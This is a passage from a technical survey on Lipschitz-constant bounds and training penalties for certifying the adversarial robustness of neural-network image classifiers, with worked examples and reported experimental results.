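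The product is exact only if the direction that each layer stretches most, after passing through the activation functions, is also the direction that the next layer stretches most. The SeqLip method corrects for misalignment between neighbouring layers. In its theoretical analysis, if layers are wide and their main directions are independent and random, only about $1/\pi$ of the stretch carries over from one layer to the next, even under the most favourable pattern of active units. A ten-layer bound would then be too large by a factor of about $\pi^9$, or 30,000. This is only a rough guide, because the layers of a trained network are not independent.

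Measured looseness varies enormously. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, quote factors from about 100 to more than $10^{20}$, and they construct small networks to isolate the causes. One cause is dead neurons, units that never respond to the input. Consider

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(1000x), \qquad z = \mathrm{ReLU}(-1000y).$$

Since $y$ is never negative, $z$ is always zero and the true constant is 0, while the layer-product bound is a million. This case is easy to spot, but in a deeper network, a steep unit may respond only when an earlier unit's value falls within a certain interval. Whether the steepness matters then depends on which values the earlier unit can reach, and computing those exactly is intractable.

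A second construction rescales a single unit. Because $\mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda v) = \lambda\,\mathrm{ReLU}(v)$ for positive $\lambda$, dividing a unit's incoming weights and bias by $\lambda$ and multiplying its outgoing weights by $\lambda$ leaves the network's output unchanged, but it can make the layer-product bound arbitrarily large. For the network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, the bound and the true Lipschitz constant are both $\sqrt{2}$. Rescaling the first unit with $\lambda = 100$ keeps the first layer's norm at 1 but changes the second layer's weights to $(100, 1)$, which raises the bound to about 100.

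This kind of looseness is also the easiest to remove, because one can search for the scaling that gives the smallest bound. On an MNIST network with three layers of width 100, the search lowered the bound from 26.78 to 21.94 in 31 seconds. ECLipsE, a more elaborate method based on semidefinite programming, lowered it to 17.88 in 4 minutes and 46 seconds. Rescaling alone achieved more than half of that improvement in about a tenth of the time.

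### Semidefinite bounds

The layer-product bound uses only the fact that an activation function never stretches a change in its input. ReLU and most other common activation functions also never decrease, so a unit's output cannot move in the opposite direction to its input. LipSDP, which ECLipsE builds on, uses both facts. Kuang and colleagues explain the gain with the function $\sigma(\mu x) - \sigma(\lambda x)$, where $\mu > \lambda > 0$.

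For $\mu = 3$ and $\lambda = 2$, the layer-product bound is $\sqrt{13}\times\sqrt{2} \approx 5.1$. Suppose that a change $\Delta x$ in the input changes the two units' outputs by $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$. Because each output moves in the same direction as its unit's input and by no more than the input does,

$$\Delta_1(3\Delta x - \Delta_1) \geq 0, \qquad \Delta_2(2\Delta x - \Delta_2) \geq 0.$$

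Multiplying out the brackets confirms the identity

$$9\Delta x^2 - (\Delta_1 - \Delta_2)^2 = 2\,\Delta_1(3\Delta x - \Delta_1) + 3\,\Delta_2(2\Delta x - \Delta_2) + (3\Delta x - \Delta_1 - \Delta_2)^2 + \Delta_2^2 .$$

Every term on the right is nonnegative, so the function's output changes by at most $3|\Delta x|$, and its Lipschitz constant is at most 3.

The proof depends on the multipliers 2 and 3 in front of the two inequalities. LipSDP assigns a non-negative multiplier to every unit of the network and searches for the values that prove the smallest constant. The remaining terms must form a sum of squares, which means that a certain matrix has no negative eigenvalues. Semidefinite programming is the standard tool for optimizing under such conditions. To bound a single logit difference, one can replace the last weight matrix with the row $w_c - w_j$.

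The matrix covers all the layers at once, so the computation soon becomes too slow as networks get deeper. ECLipsE splits the condition into a sequence of small problems, each involving the weights of two neighbouring layers, so the time grows linearly with depth. It must fix the multipliers of the early layers before reaching the later ones, which usually makes the bound somewhat looser. A faster variant uses one multiplier per layer and solves each step with a formula.

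The experiments in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* include a randomly generated network with 30 layers of 60 units. LipSDP had to process it in blocks of ten layers and multiply the results.

| Method | Global bound | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Layer product | 50,682 | negligible |
| ECLipsE, one multiplier per layer | 40.4 | 0.1 s |
| ECLipsE | 3.2 | 57 s |
| LipSDP in blocks | 1.3 | 109 s |

Semidefinite methods lower the bound on this network by a factor of more than a thousand. ECLipsE lowered the bound by a factor of only 1.5 on the trained MNIST network of Kuang and colleagues, which is much shallower. Results on deep random networks therefore poorly predict the gain on a small trained classifier.

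Semidefinite bounds of this kind ignore the biases, the constants that each unit adds to its input. The function $\mathrm{ReLU}(3x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x)$ has no biases, and its Lipschitz constant is 1 because both units switch on at $x = 0$ and their slopes partly cancel. The function $\mathrm{ReLU}(3x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 2)$ has the same weights, but between 0 and 1 only the first unit is on, so the slope there is 3. A bound computed from the weights alone must hold for both functions, so it is at least 3.

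Kuang and colleagues prove that in a ReLU or tanh layer, changing only the biases can raise the true Lipschitz constant from zero to a value proportional to the number of units. The looseness of a bound that ignores the biases can multiply from layer to layer. With sine activations, it can be infinite even in a single layer, since $\sin(x) + \sin(x + \pi)$ is zero everywhere.

### Local bounds for deep networks

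Biases determine where each unit switches on, so a bound for a small ball can take them into account. At $x = 1$ with radius 0.5, both units of $\mathrm{ReLU}(3x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x)$ are on throughout the ball, and the slope is 1. At $x = 0.2$ with the same radius, either unit could be on or off, and a method that treats them separately again gives a bound of 3.

Local methods first compute, for each unit, an interval containing every value its input can take within the ball. A ReLU unit is always on if its interval is entirely positive and always off if its interval is entirely negative. If the interval contains zero, the unit is unstable and its slope could be 0 or 1. Fast-Lip, as Luo and colleagues describe it, then bounds each coordinate of the gradient. For one hidden layer, it sums the contributions of the units that are always on, then adds all the positive contributions of unstable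 units to get an upper limit, or all the negative ones to get a lower limit. If the always-on units contribute 1 in total and three unstable units could contribute 2, $-3$ and 0.5, the coordinate lies between $-2$ and 3.5, so its absolute value is at most 3.5.

For deeper networks, Fast-Lip and RecurJac work through the layers recursively, keeping an interval for each entry of the derivative matrix and combining these intervals with the next layer's weights. This avoids listing the paths, the step that made Hein and Andriushchenko's method impractical for deep networks. However, they bound each entry by its own worst case, and different entries' worst cases may require contradictory on-off patterns.

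According to *Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (Han and Kim, 2025), unstable units are the main source of error. Bound propagation typically replaces an unstable ReLU with straight lines above and below it. If the unit's input $v$ lies between $-1$ and 3, the upper line is $0.75(v + 1)$. At $v = 0$ this allows an output of 0.75, although the true output is 0. The excess widens the intervals in the next layer, which can make more units unstable there. Branch and bound reduces this error by splitting an unstable unit into "on" and "off" cases and bounding each separately. Han and Kim report that combining it with bound propagation for the derivatives comes close to the tightness of exact integer programming and still works on somewhat larger networks.

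*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* brings local information into the semidefinite approach. At each layer, the algorithm bounds the Lipschitz constant from the network's input to every unit. Multiplying this constant by the radius of the ball gives an interval around the unit's value at the centre, and the interval limits the slope of the activation function. For example, if the input to a tanh unit stays between 1.5 and 2.5, the slope lies between about 0.03 and 0.18, whereas a global method must allow anything from 0 to 1. The narrower limits go into the small semidefinite problem for that layer, and the result helps to narrow the intervals in the next. (The formula that the paper prints for tanh holds only if the interval excludes zero. Otherwise the largest slope is 1.)

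The table shows bounds for a five-layer network with 128 units per layer. The layer-product bound is 67.0, and the gradient norm at the centre of the ball is 0.235.

| Radius | Most accurate variant | Closed-form variant |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.2 | 23.0 |
| 1 | 9.2 | 20.7 |
| 1/5 | 1.6 | 15.2 |
| 1/25 | 0.95 | 11.5 |
| 1/125 | 0.30 | 10.9 |
| 1/625 | 0.235 | 10.3 |

In the smallest ball, the most accurate variant's bound matches the gradient norm at the centre, so it is exact to the digits shown. The closed-form variant takes almost no time, but its formula sets the lower slope limit of these units to zero. It therefore treats a unit that is certainly on as one that might be off, so shrinking the ball further hardly tightens the bound.

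The paper computes certificates for 20 images, using an MNIST network with three hidden layers trained with a gradient penalty. The layer-product bound of 236 gives a mean certified radius of 0.0020 in the 2-norm. Local bounds raise it to 0.0122, which is 6.14 times larger. Most of this gain does not come from locality. At a radius of 1/2, the local bound is about 60 for every image, so it hardly depends on the image, yet it is already 3.94 times smaller than the layer product. Shrinking the ball contributes the remaining factor of about 1.6.

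The certified radii are also small compared with the perturbations that attacks need to change the network's predictions. With perturbations of up to 0.5, about 40 times the mean certified radius, a standard attack made this network misclassify only 4.25% of the test images. The attack may have missed some adversarial examples, but a gap this large suggests that much of it comes from loose certificates.

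### Estimating the slope by sampling

For large networks, proven bounds were long too loose or too slow to be useful. Weng and colleagues proposed estimating the largest slope instead. Their score, CLEVER, requires only the ability to compute gradients. The algorithm draws a batch of random points from the ball around the input, computes the gradient norm of the logit difference at each point, and records the largest value. It repeats this for many batches.

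The largest value in the list still tends to be too low, because random points rarely hit the steepest spot. To correct for this, the algorithm uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. If the maximum of a sample has a limiting distribution as the sample grows, that limit belongs to one of three families, and only the reverse Weibull family has a finite upper end. The algorithm fits a reverse Weibull distribution to the batch maxima and takes its upper end as the estimate of the largest slope. The score is the smaller of the ball's radius and the margin divided by this estimate.

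The score is not a certificate, because it can exceed the true distance to the decision boundary if the samples all miss a steep region. Such regions are easy to miss in high dimensions. In 784 dimensions, the inner 97% of a ball's radius contains only about $4 \times 10^{-11}$ of its volume, so almost all points drawn uniformly lie in a thin outer shell. They would probably miss a steep region close to the original image, where it matters most.

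In a note published in 2018, Ian Goodfellow objected that CLEVER only estimates a bound without guaranteeing it, and that gradient masking makes CLEVER overestimate the perturbation an attacker needs. Gradient masking means that a model's gradients carry little information about how its output changes. Suppose a classifier first rounds every pixel to one of a few brightness levels. Its output is then constant except for sudden jumps, and its gradient is zero at almost every input. CLEVER would estimate the slope as zero and return the full radius of the ball, however close the nearest jump might be. The theorem behind the certificate does not apply to such a classifier, because a function with jumps has no finite Lipschitz constant.

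Weng, Zhang and colleagues addressed gradient masking later that year in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018). They combined the score with a technique from research on attacks, which keeps the rounding step when computing the output but replaces it with a differentiable approximation when computing gradients. They demonstrated this on a 121-layer network for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The technique makes the score informative for models with such input transformations, but the result is still an estimate, and it also depends on how well the approximation matches the real transformation.

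The largest gradient norm found by sampling the ball is a lower bound on the true maximum slope. Dividing the margin by that norm therefore gives an upper limit on the ratio that any valid slope bound for the same ball could certify. If a proven bound gives a ratio close to this limit, a tighter bound could improve the certificate only slightly.

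## The cross-Lipschitz penalty and its experiments

Bounds on a finished network's slope show how robust that network provably is, but larger certificates require networks whose logit differences change slowly in the first place. To train such networks, Hein and Andriushchenko penalize the gradients of all score differences at the training points $x_1, \dots, x_n$:

$$\Omega(f) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big( \frac{1}{K^2} \sum_{j=1}^{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big\|\nabla (f_j - f_k)(x_i)\big\|_2^2 \Big).$$

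The training objective is the average cross-entropy loss over the training points plus $\lambda\,\Omega(f)$, where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The certificate divides the logit differences by their slopes. Minimizing the loss enlarges the differences, and the penalty reduces the slopes.

The penalty would be useless on its own. A classifier with constant scores has a penalty of zero, and dividing every score by ten makes the penalty 100 times smaller without moving the decision boundary or changing any certificate. The cross-entropy loss counteracts this shrinking because it rises when the correct class's lead over the other classes falls.

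### Properties and cost

A linear classifier with scores $4x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 + 5x_2$ has the gradient difference $(3,-4)$. Its squared norm, 25, appears twice in the sum, once for each order of the two classes, and dividing by $K^2 = 4$ gives a penalty of 12.5. Adding $10x_1$ to both scores leaves the penalty at 12.5. In general, adding the same function to every score changes neither the penalty nor the cross-entropy loss.

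Multiplying out the squares gives a second form of the penalty. If $v_l$ is the gradient of score $l$ at a training point and $\bar v$ is the average of these gradients over the classes, then

$$\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{l,m=1}^{K} \|v_l - v_m\|_2^2 = \frac{2}{K}\sum_{l=1}^{K} \|v_l - \bar v\|_2^2 .$$

The penalty therefore measures how widely the class gradients spread around their average. Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, object to the amount of computation, since $K$ classes have $K(K-1)/2$ gradient differences, which makes 4,950 norms for a dataset with 100 classes. The second form needs only 100 norms, although training still requires computing all 100 gradients.

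For kernel classifiers, the scores are weighted sums $f_l(x) = \sum_r \alpha_{lr}\, k(x_r, x)$ over the training points, and training adjusts the coefficients $\alpha_{lr}$. The gradient at a fixed point is linear in these coefficients, so the squared norm of a gradient difference is convex in them. The cross-entropy loss is convex too, which means every local minimum of the full objective is a global one.

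The usual penalty for kernel classifiers is a squared norm defined by the kernel. With a Gaussian kernel, it penalizes derivatives of every order. Hein and Andriushchenko consider the higher-order part irrelevant for robustness, which is too strong a claim. Their theorem contains only first derivatives, but it uses their values throughout a ball, and the second derivatives determine how quickly the slope can grow away from the centre.

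For a network with one hidden layer, the penalty has a closed form. Let $u_r$ again be the input weights of hidden unit $r$, and let $\bar w_{lr}$ be the unit's output weight for class $l$ minus its average output weight over all classes. Then

$$\Omega(f) = \frac{2}{nK} \sum_{r,s} \Big(\sum_{l} \bar w_{lr}\bar w_{ls}\Big)\, \langle u_r, u_s\rangle \sum_{i} \sigma'(\langle u_r, x_i\rangle)\,\sigma'(\langle u_s, x_i\rangle).$$

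Each pair of hidden units contributes a product of three numbers: one from the output weights, one from the input weights and one from the activation slopes at the training points. A program can compute each kind of number for all pairs with a single matrix product. (The formula printed in the paper lacks a factor of $K$ and can even be negative. A unit with output weight 1 for both of two classes should contribute nothing, but the printed version gives it a negative contribution.)

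Deep networks have no comparably simple formula, so the training program has to differentiate the scores with respect to the pixels and then differentiate the resulting penalty with respect to the weights. This is possible for any standard architecture but takes much longer than ordinary training.

### Gradients at points and gradients in a ball

The penalty acts on gradients at training points, while the certificate depends on the largest gradient in a ball around a test point. Hein and Andriushchenko call the penalty a proxy for this maximum. They also write that minimizing the objective "automatically enforces robustness", a stronger claim than the mathematics supports.

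A one-dimensional example shows why. Suppose a two-class problem has a training point from class 1 at $x = 0$ and one from class 2 at $x = 1$. One classifier's logit difference, class 1 minus class 2, is $\cos(\pi x)$, and another's is $\cos(9\pi x)$. Both functions equal 1 at the first point and $-1$ at the second, with a slope of zero at each, so the two classifiers have the same training loss and a penalty of zero. But the decision boundary is 0.5 away from the first training point for the first classifier and 0.056 away for the second. The certificates at that point, which account for the steeper slopes between the training points, are 0.35 and 0.039.

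Trained networks are less extreme, but their gradients also get larger away from the points where training penalized them. Jakubovitz and Giryes trained networks on MNIST with a penalty on the Jacobian, the matrix whose rows are the gradients of the scores themselves. They then compared the Jacobian's average norm at the original images and at the same images altered by DeepFool, an attack that follows gradients to the decision boundary.

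| Training | Original images | Altered images | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.140 | 0.188 | 34% |
| Adversarial training | 0.141 | 0.143 | 1% |
| Jacobian penalty | 0.0315 | 0.055 | 75% |

The penalty lowered the norm at the altered images by a factor of more than three, so its effect extends beyond the points it acts on. But it lowered the norm at the original images even more, and a certificate based on those values would be too large. The maximum over a ball could also be higher than the norm at the one altered image the attack found.

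More is lost in moving from training images to test images. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tracked the gradient of the loss while training convolutional networks on enlarged CIFAR-10 images. Its average norm fell on the training images and rose on the test images, and the gap widened with image size. Part of the rise may come from test images that the network misclassified with growing confidence, because the gradient of the loss depends on both the predicted probabilities and the slopes of the scores.

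More elaborate formulas based on a single point have the same limitation. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *On Connections between Regularizations for Improving DNN Robustness*, estimate the distance to the decision boundary from the gradient and Hessian of the loss at the input. They describe this as a formal guarantee for piecewise linear networks, but the formula assumes that the network stays linear all the way to the boundary, and it can overestimate the distance even then. For example, if a linear two-class classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 and the logit difference has slope $\nu$, the formula gives a distance of $2.67/\nu$, while the true distance is $\ln(9)/\nu \approx 2.20/\nu$.

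Sampling the gradient at more points would improve the estimate but would not prove a bound, which was Goodfellow's objection to CLEVER. A small cross-Lipschitz penalty makes a good certificate likely, but a certificate still requires a bound on the slope over the whole ball. Later methods include such a bound in the training objective.

### The 2017 experiments on shallow classifiers

Hein and Andriushchenko compared their penalty with standard regularization on kernel classifiers and on networks with one hidden layer, for which they could compute certificates. They measured all perturbations in the 2-norm. They derived each certificate from their theorem, using the slope bounds described in the previous section and a binary search for the best ball.

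They obtained the attack radii with their own attack, which replaces the classifier with its linear approximation at the original image and finds the shortest perturbation that would produce a tie between two classes while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. This perturbation points against the gradient of the logit difference, except where a pixel reaches its limit. The real classifier is not linear, so a binary search then adjusts the perturbation until the altered image lies on the decision boundary. Attacks that recompute the gradient along the way can find shorter perturbations, so these attack radii may be well above the true distances.

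Hein and Andriushchenko report these averages for Gaussian kernel classifiers on the MNIST test images:

| Regularization | Test error | Attack radius | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.23% | 2.39 | 0.037 |
| Standard kernel penalty | 1.48% | 1.91 | 0.058 |
| Cross-Lipschitz penalty | 1.44% | 3.12 | 0.045 |

Compared with the standard penalty, the cross-Lipschitz penalty raised the attack radius by 63% and lowered the certificate by 22%. These results are compatible because the true distance may lie anywhere between the certificate and the attack radius, and with the cross-Lipschitz penalty the attack radius is about 70 times the certificate. The penalty probably made these classifiers more robust, since the slope bound for kernels is known to be loose, but the certificates do not prove it.

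The neural networks had 1,024 hidden units with the softplus activation $\frac{1}{10}\log(1 + e^{10v})$, a smooth approximation of ReLU. Hein and Andriushchenko compared the cross-Lipschitz penalty with weight decay and dropout, trying two learning rates and four regularization strengths for each method. They trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in three settings:

- plain training on the original images
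- data augmentation, with random rotations of up to 9 degrees and random crops, plus mirroring and changes of brightness and contrast for CIFAR-10
- adversarial training, in which adversarial examples in the maximum norm replaced half of each batch

On MNIST, the cross-Lipschitz penalty gave larger certificates and attack radii than the other two methods, with similar or lower test error. Adversarial training improved both measures further. Data augmentation did not make the networks more robust, which surprised Hein and Andriushchenko.

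For one test image of the digit 1, the attack needed a perturbation of 1.2 against the network with weight decay, 1.1 against the one with dropout and 2.6 against the one with the cross-Lipschitz penalty. The image altered to fool the cross-Lipschitz network looked like something between a 1 and an 8, so the new prediction of 8 was reasonable. This image is a favourable example, though. For further images in the paper's supplement, the captions describe the new predictions of all the neural networks as clearly wrong. In one of these, the attack needed a perturbation of 2.7 against the cross-Lipschitz network, so a digit can stay legible even after a perturbation that large.

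On CIFAR-10 with data augmentation, the cross-Lipschitz penalty did well on test error and attack radius, but its certificates were not significantly better than those of the other methods. Augmentation reduced test error but barely changed either measure of robustness. Adversarial training improved both robustness measures.

Hein and Andriushchenko suspect that a network with one hidden layer is too weak a classifier for CIFAR-10. This is plausible, because a small margin limits the certificate however flat the network is. The distance between training points and test balls or the looseness of the slope bound could also explain the result, and the experiment does not separate these causes.

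The third dataset, the German Traffic Sign Benchmark, has 43 classes, 34,209 training images and 12,630 test images. On it, the cross-Lipschitz penalty gave larger attack radii than weight decay, but dropout gave similar radii and a much lower test error. The certificates for weight decay and the cross-Lipschitz penalty were slightly larger than those for dropout.

The certificates therefore show a clear gain only on MNIST. The experiments still mattered historically because they reported proven distances alongside attack radii, when most papers on defences reported only attack radii.

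### The residual network

Hein and Andriushchenko tested the penalty on a 32-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10. Residual networks add the input of each block of layers to its output, which makes deep networks easier to train. Computing the penalty by automatic differentiation slowed training by a factor of 10. The attack radii were two to three times larger than with weight decay or dropout, both with and without data augmentation, and the test error was slightly higher.

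No certificate was available for this network, because the slope bound covered only networks with one hidden layer. The only evidence for its robustness is attack radii, from an attack whose direction is set by the gradient at the original image. This is a weak test of a method that reshapes gradients. If the penalty flattens the network near an image but not farther away, the gradient at the image may point in a poor direction, and the attack radius can grow more than the true distance does. The two- to threefold gain is encouraging, but it could have been smaller under a stronger attack.

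### Comparison with other gradient penalties

The cross-Lipschitz penalty weights all pairs of classes equally. With ten classes there are 45 pairs, but the certificate depends only on the nine that involve the predicted class. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues compare this penalty with one on the gradient of the loss, which gives more weight to the classes that compete for the prediction.

They start from the effect of an attack. To first order, a perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ can raise the loss $\mathcal{L}$ by $\varepsilon$ times the dual norm of its gradient, so training should keep that norm small. Let $q_k(x)$ be the probability that the network assigns to class $k$, and let $y$ be the correct class. For the cross-entropy loss and the 2-norm, the squared norm of the gradient is

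$$\|\nabla_x \mathcal{L}\|_2^2 = \Big\| \sum_{k \neq y} q_k(x)\, \big(\nabla f_y(x) - \nabla f_k(x)\big) \Big\|_2^2 .$$

Every difference in this sum involves the correct class, and each other class is weighted by its probability. If the network assigns probabilities of 0.90 to "cat", 0.09 to "fox" and 0.01 to "truck" for a picture of a cat, the cat–fox gradient difference has nine times the weight of the cat–truck one. The fox–truck difference has no separate term, whereas in the cross-Lipschitz penalty it counts as much as the other two. The loss-gradient penalty also takes less computation, because the loss is a single number and needs only one gradient per image.

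With two classes, the penalties differ only in how they weight the same slope. Guo and colleagues work this out for ReLU networks. If $p$ is the probability of the correct class and $\nu$ is the gradient norm of the logit difference at the input, each penalty is $\nu^2$ times a factor that depends at most on $p$. Their comparison includes a penalty on the curvature of the loss. (This is not the curvature of the logit difference, which is zero wherever a ReLU network is linear.)

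| Penalty | Factor | $p = 0.6$ | $p = 0.9$ | $p = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-Lipschitz | $1/2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Curvature of the loss | $p(1-p)$ | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.0099 |
| Squared gradient of the loss | $(1-p)^2$ | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

The loss-gradient penalty is close to zero at inputs that the network classifies correctly with high confidence. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues consider this sensible, since only points near the decision boundary need flatter slopes. But it is a drawback for certificates, because a network can reduce the penalty by becoming more confident instead of flatter. Suppose the logit difference at some input is 2 and its slope is 1. Multiplying all scores by three raises these to 6 and 3 but leaves the certificate unchanged. The loss-gradient penalty falls by a factor of about 260, while the cross-Lipschitz penalty rises ninefold.

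In experiments, the weighted penalty nevertheless did better. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained networks with six convolutional layers on CIFAR-10, using different penalties and several kinds of adversarial training at a range of strengths. They measured accuracy and the share of images whose prediction an iterative attack could change with a perturbation of 0.5% of the pixel range in the maximum norm. Loss-gradient penalties and adversarial training gave nearly the same trade-off between the two measures. The cross-Lipschitz penalty gave a much worse trade-off at high strengths.

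A likely reason is that a strong cross-Lipschitz penalty lowers accuracy by flattening the network everywhere, including between classes that are not in competition. The experiment did not isolate that cause. It also did not include certificates, so the result ranks the penalties by their resistance to small attacks but does not show which produces larger proven distances.

The comparison with the Jacobian penalty is simpler, because the two penalties are nearly the same. The Jacobian penalty sums the squared norms of the class gradients, and this sum splits into two parts:

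$$\sum_{l=1}^{K} \|v_l\|_2^2 = \sum_{l=1}^{K} \|v_l - \bar v\|_2^2 + K\,\|\bar v\|_2^2 .$$

The first part is $K/2$ times the cross-Lipschitz penalty at that point. The second part penalizes the component that all the scores share. Subtracting the average row of the network's last weight matrix from every row removes this component without changing any prediction. For the linear classifier above, the Jacobian penalty is 43, and subtracting the average score lowers it to 12.5, which is the cross-Lipschitz part alone.

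Guo and colleagues conjectured such an equivalence, and their experiments support it. They trained two small networks on two-class problems, ten times each, and found that the two penalties performed similarly against four attacks. But Jakubovitz and Giryes report that their Jacobian penalty beat the cross-Lipschitz penalty and other defences under two attacks and was competitive under a third. They applied it in a second phase after ordinary training and used the square root of the sum. The two penalties favour the same predictions once their strengths match, so these training details probably explain the advantage better than the choice between gradients and gradient differences.

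## Penalties on the proven bound itself

A training program can compute a valid slope bound at every step and include it in the objective, instead of penalizing gradients only at the training images. The layer-product bound and its refinements are built from matrix norms, so gradient descent can reduce them along with the classification error. A lower objective then means larger certificates on the training images.

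The bound must be quick to compute, because training computes it thousands of times. This rules out semidefinite programming for all but small networks and leaves methods that need little more than matrix products.

### Raising the rivals' scores

In Lipschitz-margin training, by Tsuzuku and colleagues, the user chooses a radius $r$ to certify. By the $\sqrt{2}$ certificate, a correctly classified image is safe up to $r$ if the correct class $y$ leads every other class by more than $\sqrt{2}\,rL$. The training program adds this amount to every score except that of the correct class and computes the cross-entropy loss as usual:

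$$\log\Big(1 + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{\sqrt{2}\,rL \,-\, g_j(x)}\Big), \qquad g_j(x) = f_y(x) - f_j(x).$$

If this loss is below $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, every term of the sum is below 1, so every lead exceeds $\sqrt{2}\,rL$ and the image has a certificate of at least $r$. Scaling up all the scores doesn't produce a certificate, because $L$ grows along with the leads.

The logit differences $\cos(\pi x)$ and $\cos(9\pi x)$ had the same cross-Lipschitz penalty, although the second has a decision boundary nine times closer to the training points. With $r = 0.1$ and their Lipschitz constants, $\pi$ and $9\pi$, in place of $\sqrt{2}\,L$, the losses at the training points are 0.41 and 1.98, so minimizing the loss would now favor the first.

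Tsuzuku and colleagues extend the layer-product bound to other architectures. Where a residual connection sums two branches, the bound adds their Lipschitz constants. It also includes the constant of batch normalization, which rescales each channel of a layer. Earlier penalties on weight norms left out this constant, so the rescaling could cancel the penalties' effect. Tsuzuku and colleagues estimate each spectral norm with one step of power iteration per weight update, starting from the vector saved at the previous update. This adds about as much computation as one more image in the batch.

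On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, a 16-layer residual network reached a test accuracy of 96.4%, compared with 98.3% with weight decay. Over half of the test images had a certificate above 0.029 in the 2-norm. Under an attack with perturbations of 0.5, the network's accuracy was 55%, compared with 21% with weight decay. Adding average pooling and training for $r = 0.1$ raised the median certificate above 0.08 but cut accuracy to 86%. A very large $r$ would make a constant classifier optimal.

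Later losses use the same inequality in other ways. GloRo, as Brau and colleagues describe it, adds an extra class whose score is the highest rival score plus $\sqrt{2}\,rL$. An input is certified at radius $r$ exactly when the extra class does not win. EMMA sets the required lead for each image according to its runner-up class. Logit annealing reduces the reward for images that already exceed the target, so training concentrates on the others.

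### Dropping units that cannot change

A global bound must also cover inputs that look nothing like the data. Huang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds*, compute a separate bound for each training image. Like other local methods, theirs starts with an interval for every unit's input over the ball. A unit whose output is constant over the ball passes no change on, so the method deletes its row from the weight matrix before it and its column from the matrix after it. Let $I_l$ be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit of layer $l$ that can vary and a 0 for the rest. The bound is

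$$L(x) \leq \|W_N I_{N-1}\|_2 \cdots \|I_2 W_2 I_1\|_2\, \|I_1 W_1\|_2 .$$

Deleting rows or columns never increases a spectral norm, so this product never exceeds the global one.

An ordinary ReLU is constant only for negative inputs. To create a second constant region, Huang and colleagues clip each unit at an upper threshold $\theta$, which the network learns. A three-layer example shows how much this can help. Let

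$$W_1 = W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 2 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_3 = (1\;\;1\;\;1), \qquad \theta = 1.$$

The spectral norms are 3, 3 and $\sqrt{3}$, so the global bound is $9\sqrt{3} \approx 15.6$. Now take the input $(1, -1, 0)$ and perturbations of up to 0.1.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to layer 1 | 2.7 to 3.3 | −2.2 to −1.8 | −0.1 to 0.1 |
| Output of layer 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 to 0.1 |
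| Input to layer 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 to 0.1 |
| Output of layer 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 to 0.1 |

Only the third unit of each layer can vary. The three reduced matrices each have a single nonzero entry of 1, so the local bound is 1. This is also the true local constant, since raising the third coordinate from 0 raises the output at rate 1. Without clipping, the first unit would stay in the product, and the bound would be $9\sqrt{2} \approx 12.7$.

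In training, the local bound replaces the global one in a loss such as GloRo's, and a further penalty encourages units to become constant. Huang and colleagues show that the local bound helps little unless it is used in training. BCP, an earlier method that combines a global Lipschitz bound with intervals for the units, certified 51.3% of CIFAR-10 test images at a 2-norm radius of 36/255 (about 0.14). Applying the local bound to the BCP-trained network raised this to 51.8%. Training with the local bound raised it to 54.3% and increased clean accuracy (accuracy on unperturbed images) from 65.7% to 70.7%.

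Each image now needs its own power iteration, and stopping it early sharply reduces certified accuracy. With a random starting vector and two iterations per update, clean accuracy was 76.7% but certified accuracy was only 0.5%, because the network had learned to exploit the error in the estimate. Ten iterations raised certified accuracy to 51.6%. Starting from each image's stored vector from the previous pass through the data gave 54.3% with two iterations.

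The choice of activation function mattered more than the local bound. MaxMin takes two values and outputs the larger and the smaller, so it discards neither. Replacing ReLU with MaxMin raised GloRo's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 49.3% to 58.4%. Adding the local bound to a MaxMin network brought certified accuracy to 60.7%, with a clean accuracy of 77.4%.

### A constant for each logit difference

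Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, put the certified radius itself into the objective. For each correctly classified image, they add a penalty that falls as the radius grows. The radius is the smallest ratio $g_j(x)/L_j$, where $L_j$ bounds the slope of that particular logit difference. A minimum depends on one rival class at a time, so they replace it with a smooth version that involves all of them:

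$$R_t(x) = -\frac{1}{t}\log \sum_{j \neq y} e^{-t\, g_j(x)/L_j}.$$

This number is never above the true minimum and at most $\log(K-1)/t$ below it, so it is still a valid certificate when positive.

For the constants $L_j$, they developed a method called LipLT. It starts from the identity

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(v) = \tfrac{1}{2}v + \tfrac{1}{2}|v| .$$

The first half is linear, so the weight matrices on either side of it can be multiplied together before taking a norm. The second half changes at most half as fast as its input. For a network with one hidden layer, this gives

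$$L \leq \tfrac{1}{2}\|W_2 W_1\|_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\|W_2\|_2\|W_1\|_2 .$$

For the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(3x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x)$, the product $W_2W_1$ is $3 - 2 = 1$, and the LipLT bound is $0.5 + 2.55 = 3.05$. The layer-product bound was 5.1 and the semidefinite bound was 3, so LipLT's short formula achieves nearly all of the semidefinite improvement in this example.

With three weight matrices, the bound is the average of four numbers:

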